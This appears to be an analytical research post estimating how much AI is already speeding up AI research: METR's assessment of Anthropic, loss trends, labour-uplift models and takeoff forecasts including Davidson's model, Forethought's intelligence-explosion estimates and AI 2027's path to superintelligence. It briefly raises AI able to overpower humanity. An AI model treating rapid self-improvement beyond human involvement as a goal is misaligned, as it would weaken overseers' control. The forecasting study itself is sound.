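*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under ordinary scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computation than the last, so one would expect the curve to flatten.

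The sevenfold figure has several possible explanations. One is that AI is speeding up its own development, and some evidence supports this. METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with most of that acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

One explanation is a backlog of unused improvements. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers had already found most of the improvements, and OpenAI then applied them together, using chips it had not been able to use well before. The commenter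 treats this as the default explanation.

The slow years before 2026 fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though nearly three years separate them. The 7.1 figure therefore compares an unusually fast period with an unusually slow one. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 about three and a half years later, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. The pace of 2026 is about four times that average, which is still a large difference but well below 7.1.

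Larger training runs could also explain part of the drop. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from better algorithms and how much from more computation, so OpenAI's record doesn't yet measure algorithmic progress.

The measurement may have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. If the new system splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That could hide several years of slow improvement and make the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The sample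 is also all code, so a model trained on more code might do better on it without being better at much else.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. It hardly moved between 2023 and 2025, when reasoning models were making AI far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses in open-weight models. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast (95% interval 35 to 75%) as it did among the best open-weight models overall. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published Anthropic's loss curve, which researchers can compare with OpenAI's.

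The backlog seems to be the most likely main cause of the break, because it fits the timing and also explains the flat years before. AI may also have contributed by helping researchers finish and combine their improvements. If the backlog was the main cause, the fall in loss should slow down in 2027 as OpenAI runs out of stored improvements, but if AI labour was, the fall should continue at about the same pace or get steeper. Pachocki leans towards faster progress, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

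### What would show how progress responds to labour

Premise 4 depends on how much faster algorithms improve when research labour grows but the supply of chips doesn't. Even a perfect record of past progress would not include this number, because the progress was made by human researchers whose numbers grew gradually while their computers improved. If AI can do the work, a company could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers in a few months.

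The best historical evidence compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a group of problem-solving programs. The figures for the two imaginary fields above would be 1 and 4, so the evidence is consistent with almost anything between a short burst and a very long one.

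AI companies could narrow that range. Davidson wants them to test each year's methods at the previous year's scale, which would exclude gains that come only from larger training runs. If they also published how many researchers they employed, how much computation their research agents used and how much went to experiments, outsiders could begin to separate the effects of labour and computation. Companies have published few of these figures, probably because competitors would also learn a lot from them.

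An experiment would give more direct evidence than the historical record. A company could give several teams the same training problem and experiment compute, but let some run ten times as many research agents as others, and then test their improvements on a larger model. If the teams with more agents made little more progress, premise 4's conclusion would still stand, although its reading of history is wrong. If they made several times as much progress, even a history of slow progress would be a poor guide.

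Extra labour may speed up some kinds of improvement more than others. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who observed that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different data and comparing the results. Since data accounted for most of the savings in Patel and Han's experiment, extra labour might greatly speed up that part of the work. A change like the transformer is harder to find this way, because much of its advantage appears only in large training runs. Even a thousand agents testing such a change on small models could measure only a slight improvement and move on.

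## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic, whose researchers already rely on AI agents, let METR look inside the company. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This kind of study is the nearest substitute for an experiment that gives some teams ten times as many research agents as others, which no company has published. Other analysts disagree about how much of the speedup AI caused, and about how much faster AI makes the people who use it.

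### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

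The team didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The dates matter because a model can help with research inside a company long before the public hears of it.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

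score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers fit all these values together to a large table of scores, which lets them compare models that have no benchmark in common. The method works less well once models score close to 100%, because a strong model and a slightly stronger one then get almost the same score. METR warns that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

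On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR settled on about 2, but says it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

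It also limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, AI adds 0.72 to an old pace of 1, and other causes add 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica notes that these other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

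Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

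METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. During this period, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. There is little sign that METR set out to find a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The 1.9 figure deserves more confidence than the 80% because outsiders can reanalyse the scores behind it, while they have to take the 80% on trust.

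### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August 2026 risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but put it at less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times.

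A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), to meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed this threshold. Anthropic later said in its stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold very soon. Cotra thinks it already has.

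The estimates rose quickly during 2026. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5. A later Anthropic document gave about 1.7, or about 1.9 with recent internal models included. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error, but all of Anthropic's figures are higher than Greenblatt expected.

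### Other explanations for the faster pace

Both companies may have got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting the method a year after OpenAI. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of forum notes, that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

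This would also explain METR's figure of 1.4. If OpenAI was already moving faster before October 2025, the industry as a whole would have sped up less afterwards. The timing is a slight problem, because Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. But Anthropic may have needed those months to expand this kind of training.

A single large jump could account for part of the 1.9, but not all of it. Judging only by Anthropic's public models, a new family of larger models, called Mythos, could have raised scores sharply once without otherwise changing the pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out. When dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one.

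More data should help separate these explanations. A switch to a better training method should make the line steeper but still straight, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if better models keep making researchers faster. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell which is happening. METR may have better evidence in the material that Anthropic removed, which is the main reason to give its 80% some weight despite these objections.

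### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than labour. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, estimates a labour uplift of about ten times.

It starts with the split between training compute and algorithms. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up when measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each used to grow fourfold a year, giving a 16-fold gain in effective compute. Twice that pace means a gain of 16², or 256-fold. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 64-fold, and since 64 is 4³, they must improve three times as fast as before. More generally, if algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress and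 overall progress is now *m* times as fast, algorithms must be improving

x = 1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast. With *m* at 2, a share of one half gives 3, and a share of two-thirds gives 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are so uncertain.

The next step splits the work on algorithms between labour and experiment compute. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

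x = L^α × E^(1−α)

Here *L* is the labour uplift, *E* is how much experiment compute has grown beyond its old trend, and α is the importance of labour. Cotra treats the two inputs as equally important, so α is one half. Cotra also assumes experiment compute has stayed on trend, so *E* is 1. The labour uplift is then *x* squared, or 4 to 9 times.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs a growing labour uplift to keep up its new pace. With this adjustment, Cotra's estimate is about ten times, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

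This step can matter a lot. Suppose algorithms used to improve fourfold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast. That pace requires a labour uplift of 6.25 at the start. After six months, algorithms are 2.8 times better than they would have been at the old pace. If ideas slowly become harder to find, so that each 16-fold improvement in algorithms halves each researcher's contribution to the algorithms' growth rate, the uplift needed by then is about 10.5. If each twofold improvement halves that contribution, the uplift needed is 50.

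The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the second step's result, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The starting case assumes that overall progress has doubled, algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute has stayed on trend.

| Assumption changed | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
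|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, not 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Labour matters more (α = 0.7) | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Labour matters less (α = 0.4) | 3.0 | 15.6 |
| Experiment compute has doubled relative to its trend | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Reasonable inputs can therefore give an uplift of 3 or 15. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of compute, which may be impossible if each is of little use without the other. In one version of the formula, where labour is a weaker substitute for compute, even unlimited labour could only double the speed at which algorithms improve, so tripling it would require more experiment compute.

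Cotra's tenfold uplift is as if researchers did everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to each other, which is different from giving each of them nine assistants. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many, since large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

### How much of the credit belongs to experiment compute

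The assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend is probably wrong. If AI lets researchers write three times as many experiments, their company has a strong reason to buy the chips to run them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once this is taken into account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His formula comes from Greenblatt:

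software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers three times as productive and Anthropic triples its experiment compute to match, the extra labour multiplies progress by 3^0.55, or 1.83, and the extra compute multiplies it by 3^0.45, or 1.64, for a combined factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%, whatever the size of the matched increase. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

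This argument rests mainly on what a sensible company would do, because Anthropic hasn't published how its experiment compute grew. It has some indirect support, since METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not experiment compute. Anthropic could probably afford more chips, too. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

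Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes staff interviews that suggest the same. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another said they were short of ideas and compute, but no longer short of code.

Tadepalli's split depends on Anthropic being able to add compute at a constant cost. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. By Barlark's account, for AI to deserve the full 80%, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. Otherwise, AI would deserve that much only if Anthropic had been very slow to move chips to research, making less than a third of the best adjustment within a year. Tadepalli finds such a slow response implausible, since dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions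 an AI company makes.

METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's contribution because the company had little use for it until AI could write the experiments. That is reasonable for estimating what would have happened without AI, but it would be misleading to use the 80% to predict what better AI would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

Tadepalli's argument also lowers the labour uplift that Cotra's calculation requires. If labour and experiment compute both triple, algorithms improve three times as fast, so researchers need a threefold speedup rather than a ninefold one. This doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. A threefold uplift is still large, but it is much easier to reconcile with the other evidence about how researchers work.

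### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies about how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Researchers aren't eight times as fast overall, because they also spend time planning, reading, discussing and interpreting results.

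Kwa first treats code and other work as two inputs to research. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, and AI speeds up only the code, then

labour uplift = 8^½ × 1^½ ≈ 2.8

Surprisingly, the estimate hardly changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, more code is of limited use, so researchers would spend less of their time coding, about 17%. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster per hour, and their overall uplift would be about 2.7.

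If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend about 83% of their time coding. Coding would then need to be only 4.8 times faster per hour to produce the same increase in code, and researchers' overall uplift would be about 2.9. The overall uplift is therefore nearly the same whether the extra code comes from a huge speed-up in work of limited value or a smaller speed-up in work that researchers do all day.

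The estimate depends much more on whether the new lines of code are as useful as the old ones. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code, and an uplift of 2.1.

Wordier AI code probably doesn't explain most of the rise in Anthropic's output per person. Compared with the old level, output was 2.5 times as high in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and 5.8 and then 8 times as high in the next two quarters. Newer models would have had to become far wordier to account for that increase.

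Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an extra chart or a tool that saves a few minutes. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose, and that about half of the code might be nearly worthless. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. None of these estimates include AI's help with planning or reading results, so the total uplift could be higher.

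Kwa's simplest result is consistent with METR's figures. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 with no extra experiment compute would make algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of overall progress, overall progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's figure for all developers. If Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute 2.8-fold, overall progress would be 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's main estimate.

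Some of this agreement is luck, because the code figures are from the spring, METR's scores run to the autumn, and the calculation leaves out the fact that ideas are getting harder to find. But the calculation shows that Anthropic could have nearly doubled its pace without its researchers becoming ten times as fast.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report a larger uplift. Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 times from people using the company's internal models, which she notes is close to her own estimate. An earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users gave a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3, which suggests that a few people gave very high answers.

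Self-reports are weak evidence, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have far better models and much more practice, so they are unlikely to be wrong that AI speeds them up, but they could easily be wrong about how much. Someone who finishes a script in ten minutes instead of two hours may base their estimate on that 12-fold speedup and forget the afternoon they spent waiting for results.

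METR had already criticised such surveys when Anthropic used one to argue the opposite point. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was small, the questions offered too few answers, and their framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing reply as a "no".

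METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public material, including the survey, which Anthropic published only in summary. Surveys would be more useful if Anthropic asked more people, allowed more precise answers and compared those answers with logs of the respondents' work.

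It is harder to estimate a speed-up from OpenAI's and Google's figures. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at its employees' tasks, and its record of pretraining loss. Naam's time horizons for agents inside OpenAI and Google show which tasks the agents can finish, not how much faster the companies improve their models. A company whose agents have short horizons could still gain a lot if its researchers give them many small tasks a day. Outsiders have therefore estimated an overall acceleration from internal data for only one of the three companies, Anthropic, and it may not be typical.

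### Partial automation has come early

According to Chan and Huamani, METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. People still make the main decisions, and AI research at Anthropic is only partly automated.

This partial automation has already had a large effect, while AI is still far from mastering most other office work. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's figures of 1.4 and 1.9 imply that it has added between 32% and 72% to the pace of progress. At Anthropic, systems that can't yet do AI research alone seem to have added a good deal, whereas premise 4 of the late-task argument is that the first systems able to do it will add little.

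The evidence bears less on premise 3, which concerns mastery. By Brooks's arithmetic, a company would get a threefold labour uplift if AI took over two-thirds of its researchers' work and left the rest untouched. Even a tenfold uplift could leave a tenth of the work to people, and that tenth might include choosing which problems are worth solving, which agents still do badly. So AI could speed up research greatly and still take longer to replace the last researchers than to replace most accountants.

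But the late-task argument uses the date of full automation to predict when self-improvement will begin, and research could speed up substantially before then. In its review of the February report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. Better models already help Anthropic's researchers build the next ones faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too.

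## What the order of automation implies for recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement can begin before AI has mastered AI research, as the partial automation at Anthropic suggests. The order in which AI masters tasks affects how strong this feedback loop becomes while people are still part of it, and how much other work AI can do by the time the loop can run without them.

### Growth when AI improves itself

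Tomasik used two equations to model the intelligence *I* of AI systems. It grows at a constant rate while people build the systems, and exponentially, with dI/dt = kI, once the systems build their own successors. He doubted the second equation because he thought a system as intelligent as its designer is harder to improve than a simpler one, and he saw no reason why growth should be proportional to intelligence. He quoted Hanson's observation that computers made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks also got harder.

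A slightly more general equation makes room for these doubts:

dI/dt = kI^q

Tomasik's second equation is the case where *q* is 1. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, *q* is below 1. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year. After ten years, *I* is 36 if *q* is one half, but about 22,000 if *q* is 1. If *q* is 1.5, the equation makes *I* infinite after two years. In reality, something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would have slowed growth before then.

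Tomasik thought that speed made a stronger case for an intelligence explosion. Digital minds might need many subjective years to improve themselves, but those years could pass very quickly for the people watching. Hanson replied that faster minds would cause a single jump in output but not necessarily faster growth afterward. In the general equation, thinking faster raises *k* once and leaves *q* unchanged.

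### Why the last part of the work matters

These equations leave out the period when people and AI share the research. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of AI research 20 times faster than people. Of every 100 hours of work, the 80 that AI takes over shrink to 4 and the other 20 stay the same, so the work takes 24 hours, which is about 4.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, people would still need 20 hours, so the work would go only 5 times faster. Brooks's arithmetic about programming tools is this limiting case, in which the automated work takes no time.

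If AI did four-fifths of the work 20 times faster than people, and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would go about 4.2 times faster. If AI also did the last fifth 20 times faster, the whole job would go 20 times faster, which is nearly five times the previous pace. A single missing skill, such as research taste, can therefore hold back self-improvement for as long as AI lacks it.

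But a long wait for that skill also makes the speedup more sudden when it arrives. Suppose AI becomes 100 times faster at its 80% of the work but still can't do the rest. That barely raises the pace of research, to 4.8 times its original pace. If AI then learns the missing part and does that 100 times faster too, the pace jumps from 4.8 to 100 times the original. So if AI research is a late task because one skill is hard to automate, self-improvement may start both late and suddenly.

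*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, applies similar reasoning to an AI system that codes better than any engineer at an AI company. It estimates that such a system would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's formula alone, a fivefold speed-up would require coding to take up 81% of research time. The estimate is therefore somewhat high unless faster coding also changes how teams work. The forecast does count some gains of that kind, such as more freedom to choose between projects.

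Amdahl's formula can also be too pessimistic, because researchers who no longer write code can spend that time on other tasks. Tom Davidson accounts for this in a model of AI progress that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023. If AI does half of the tasks, people can put twice as much work into the other half, which at least doubles output. The gain could reach eightfold if a large amount of AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. If AI does 75% of the tasks, the gain ranges from 4 to 64 times. The range is wide because we know little about whether a thousand extra experiments can substitute for one well-chosen one.

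### Davidson's model of the gap

Davidson asks how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He models this as a distance and a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. His best guess is 10,000 times, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

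Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this distance is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Differences in brain size and IQ between people suggest a gap of only about two.

Companies cross the gap by improving algorithms, buying better chips and spending more on training runs. If people do all the research, Davidson's simplest calculation gives an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing it takes eight years. A fuller model, which includes more of the obstacles people would face, gives 12 years. When AI systems take over research tasks as they learn them, the time falls to about five years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions, and the median time was about three years.

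Davidson's model assumes that research on software and chips is somewhat easier for AI to automate than other cognitive work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might already do 40% of the tasks in this research. When some runs allowed for an even larger gap, the median fell from about four years to three.

A simplified model shows what happens if AI masters AI research later. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude, people close half an order of magnitude a year, and progress becomes three times as fast as soon as AI masters AI research.

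| | AI masters research after one factor of ten | AI masters research after three factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Time before AI masters AI research | 2 years | 6 years |
| Time from then until AI can do every cognitive task | 2 years | 8 months |
| Total | 4 years | 6 years 8 months |

When AI research is automated late, as in the late-task argument, full automation takes longer. AI spends six years learning other jobs before it can do AI research, but it then needs only eight more months to be able to do everything else.

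The pace of progress Davidson used now looks much too slow. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years without help from AI, but most measurements now show it doubling in about a year or less. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the late case in the table would take three years and four months in total and the early case two years, a difference of only 16 months.

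Slow adoption is another reason to doubt that the world would already have changed by then. Davidson counts a task as one that AI can do if employers could profitably hand it over within a year of making this a priority, but many employers won't do so. He expected shorter delays inside AI companies, because research tools have no outside customers to win over and face fewer regulations. AI could therefore master accountancy before AI research and still transform AI research first.

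AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if employers used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson thought it plausible that AI capable of overpowering humanity would exist before AI was actually adding that much.

In Davidson's model, a late start could also make self-improvement more sudden. The more computation it takes to train an AI that can do research, the more chips companies will own by the time they succeed, and they can use those chips to run copies of it. His best guess is that there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion human-level systems, compared with tens of thousands of people working on the most advanced software. If training took relatively little computation, companies might have too few chips to run the number of copies needed to speed up their research much.

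### When self-improvement accelerates

After the initial jump, progress can speed up further or slow down again. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) calculates which is more likely if AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. The answer depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research doubles. Software here means algorithms, data and every other source of progress except computation.

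Software progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is one half, the next doubling of efficiency requires four times as much research, so it takes longer. If *r* is 2, the next doubling requires only about 1.4 times as much research, so it takes less time. If *r* is exactly 1, the research required also doubles, and software keeps improving at a constant rate.

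Forethought's full formula also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and running short of experiment compute. Each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here *p* is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers suddenly doubles, and Forethought's median for it is 0.3. The table starts from a software doubling time of three months, which full automation then makes eight times shorter. It assumes that *r* stays constant.

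| *r* | Change in length from one doubling to the next | First doubling | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 11 days | About 8½ months |
| 1 | None | 11 days | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 11 days | 8 days |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 11 days | 2½ days |

Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1. Its median values make *q* about 1.05 in the general growth equation, so software would grow only slightly faster than the exponential growth that Tomasik distrusted. That couldn't last long, because software can't improve forever, and Forethought assumes that *r* falls as software approaches its limits. In the median case, progress speeds up at first and starts to slow after software has improved by a few factors of ten.

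The median of 1.2 for *r* depends on a series of judgements. Forethought starts with 1.4, the measured figure for image recognition. It doubles this because better training also makes models more capable, then raises the result to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers couldn't try ideas on ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because improvements will probably be harder to find by 2030. Without the two upward adjustments, *r* would be around one half or lower, and progress would slow from the start.

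Those upward adjustments are reasonable, since a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy of a weaker one. But most of the evidence for their size comes from toy experiments and studies of human productivity. The estimate doesn't justify confidence about whether there will be an explosion.

The size of the initial jump is uncertain too. Forethought imagines replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In its simple model, the 30 copies speed up software progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5 times. The combined speedup is about 15 times rather than 900 because the copies duplicate effort and experiment compute stays the same.

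In a survey that Forethought cites, five AI researchers considered the same scenario and estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers thought that having a tenth of their compute would slow them down by only 40%, which suggests that extra labour could still help a lot when chips are scarce. Both samples are small, and the survey's results depended heavily on how the question was asked. Forethought estimated that software progress would be 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

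Overall, it gives about a 60% chance that AI achieves more than three years of progress in under a year after it takes over AI research, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. These figures assume a constant supply of chips, so they are conservative in that respect.

The model applies whether AI research is automated early or late, but the order can change its inputs. If AI research comes late, weaker systems will have had longer to find the easy improvements, which lowers *r* and leaves less room for improvement before the limits. More chips would have the opposite effect. Premise 4 is right that AI's first contributions can be small, because automation starts out partial, but it doesn't follow that they stay small once the loop runs without people.

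### Dates from the AI 2027 authors

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into stages, beginning with AI research. In their April 2025 forecast, they assume that the first stage arrives in March 2027 and that the computation used for training stops growing.

| Stage | Median date | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
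| Superhuman coder: better and faster than a company's best engineer | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 15% chance of none; otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best researcher, but faster | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best people at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

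In the forecast's last step, AI does 95 years of human work in about five months. The forecast depends on very large speed-ups and on the 95-year figure, which is a guess with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that it relies heavily on intuition.

The forecasters gave a 15% chance that AI would go straight from coder to researcher, partly because of Moravec's paradox, since people are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard. In their main scenario, AI still has to master at least one more skill after coding before it can do AI research. They expected this to take about four months with AI doing much of the work, instead of four years.

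In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. By August, they had raised their estimate to 70–90%.

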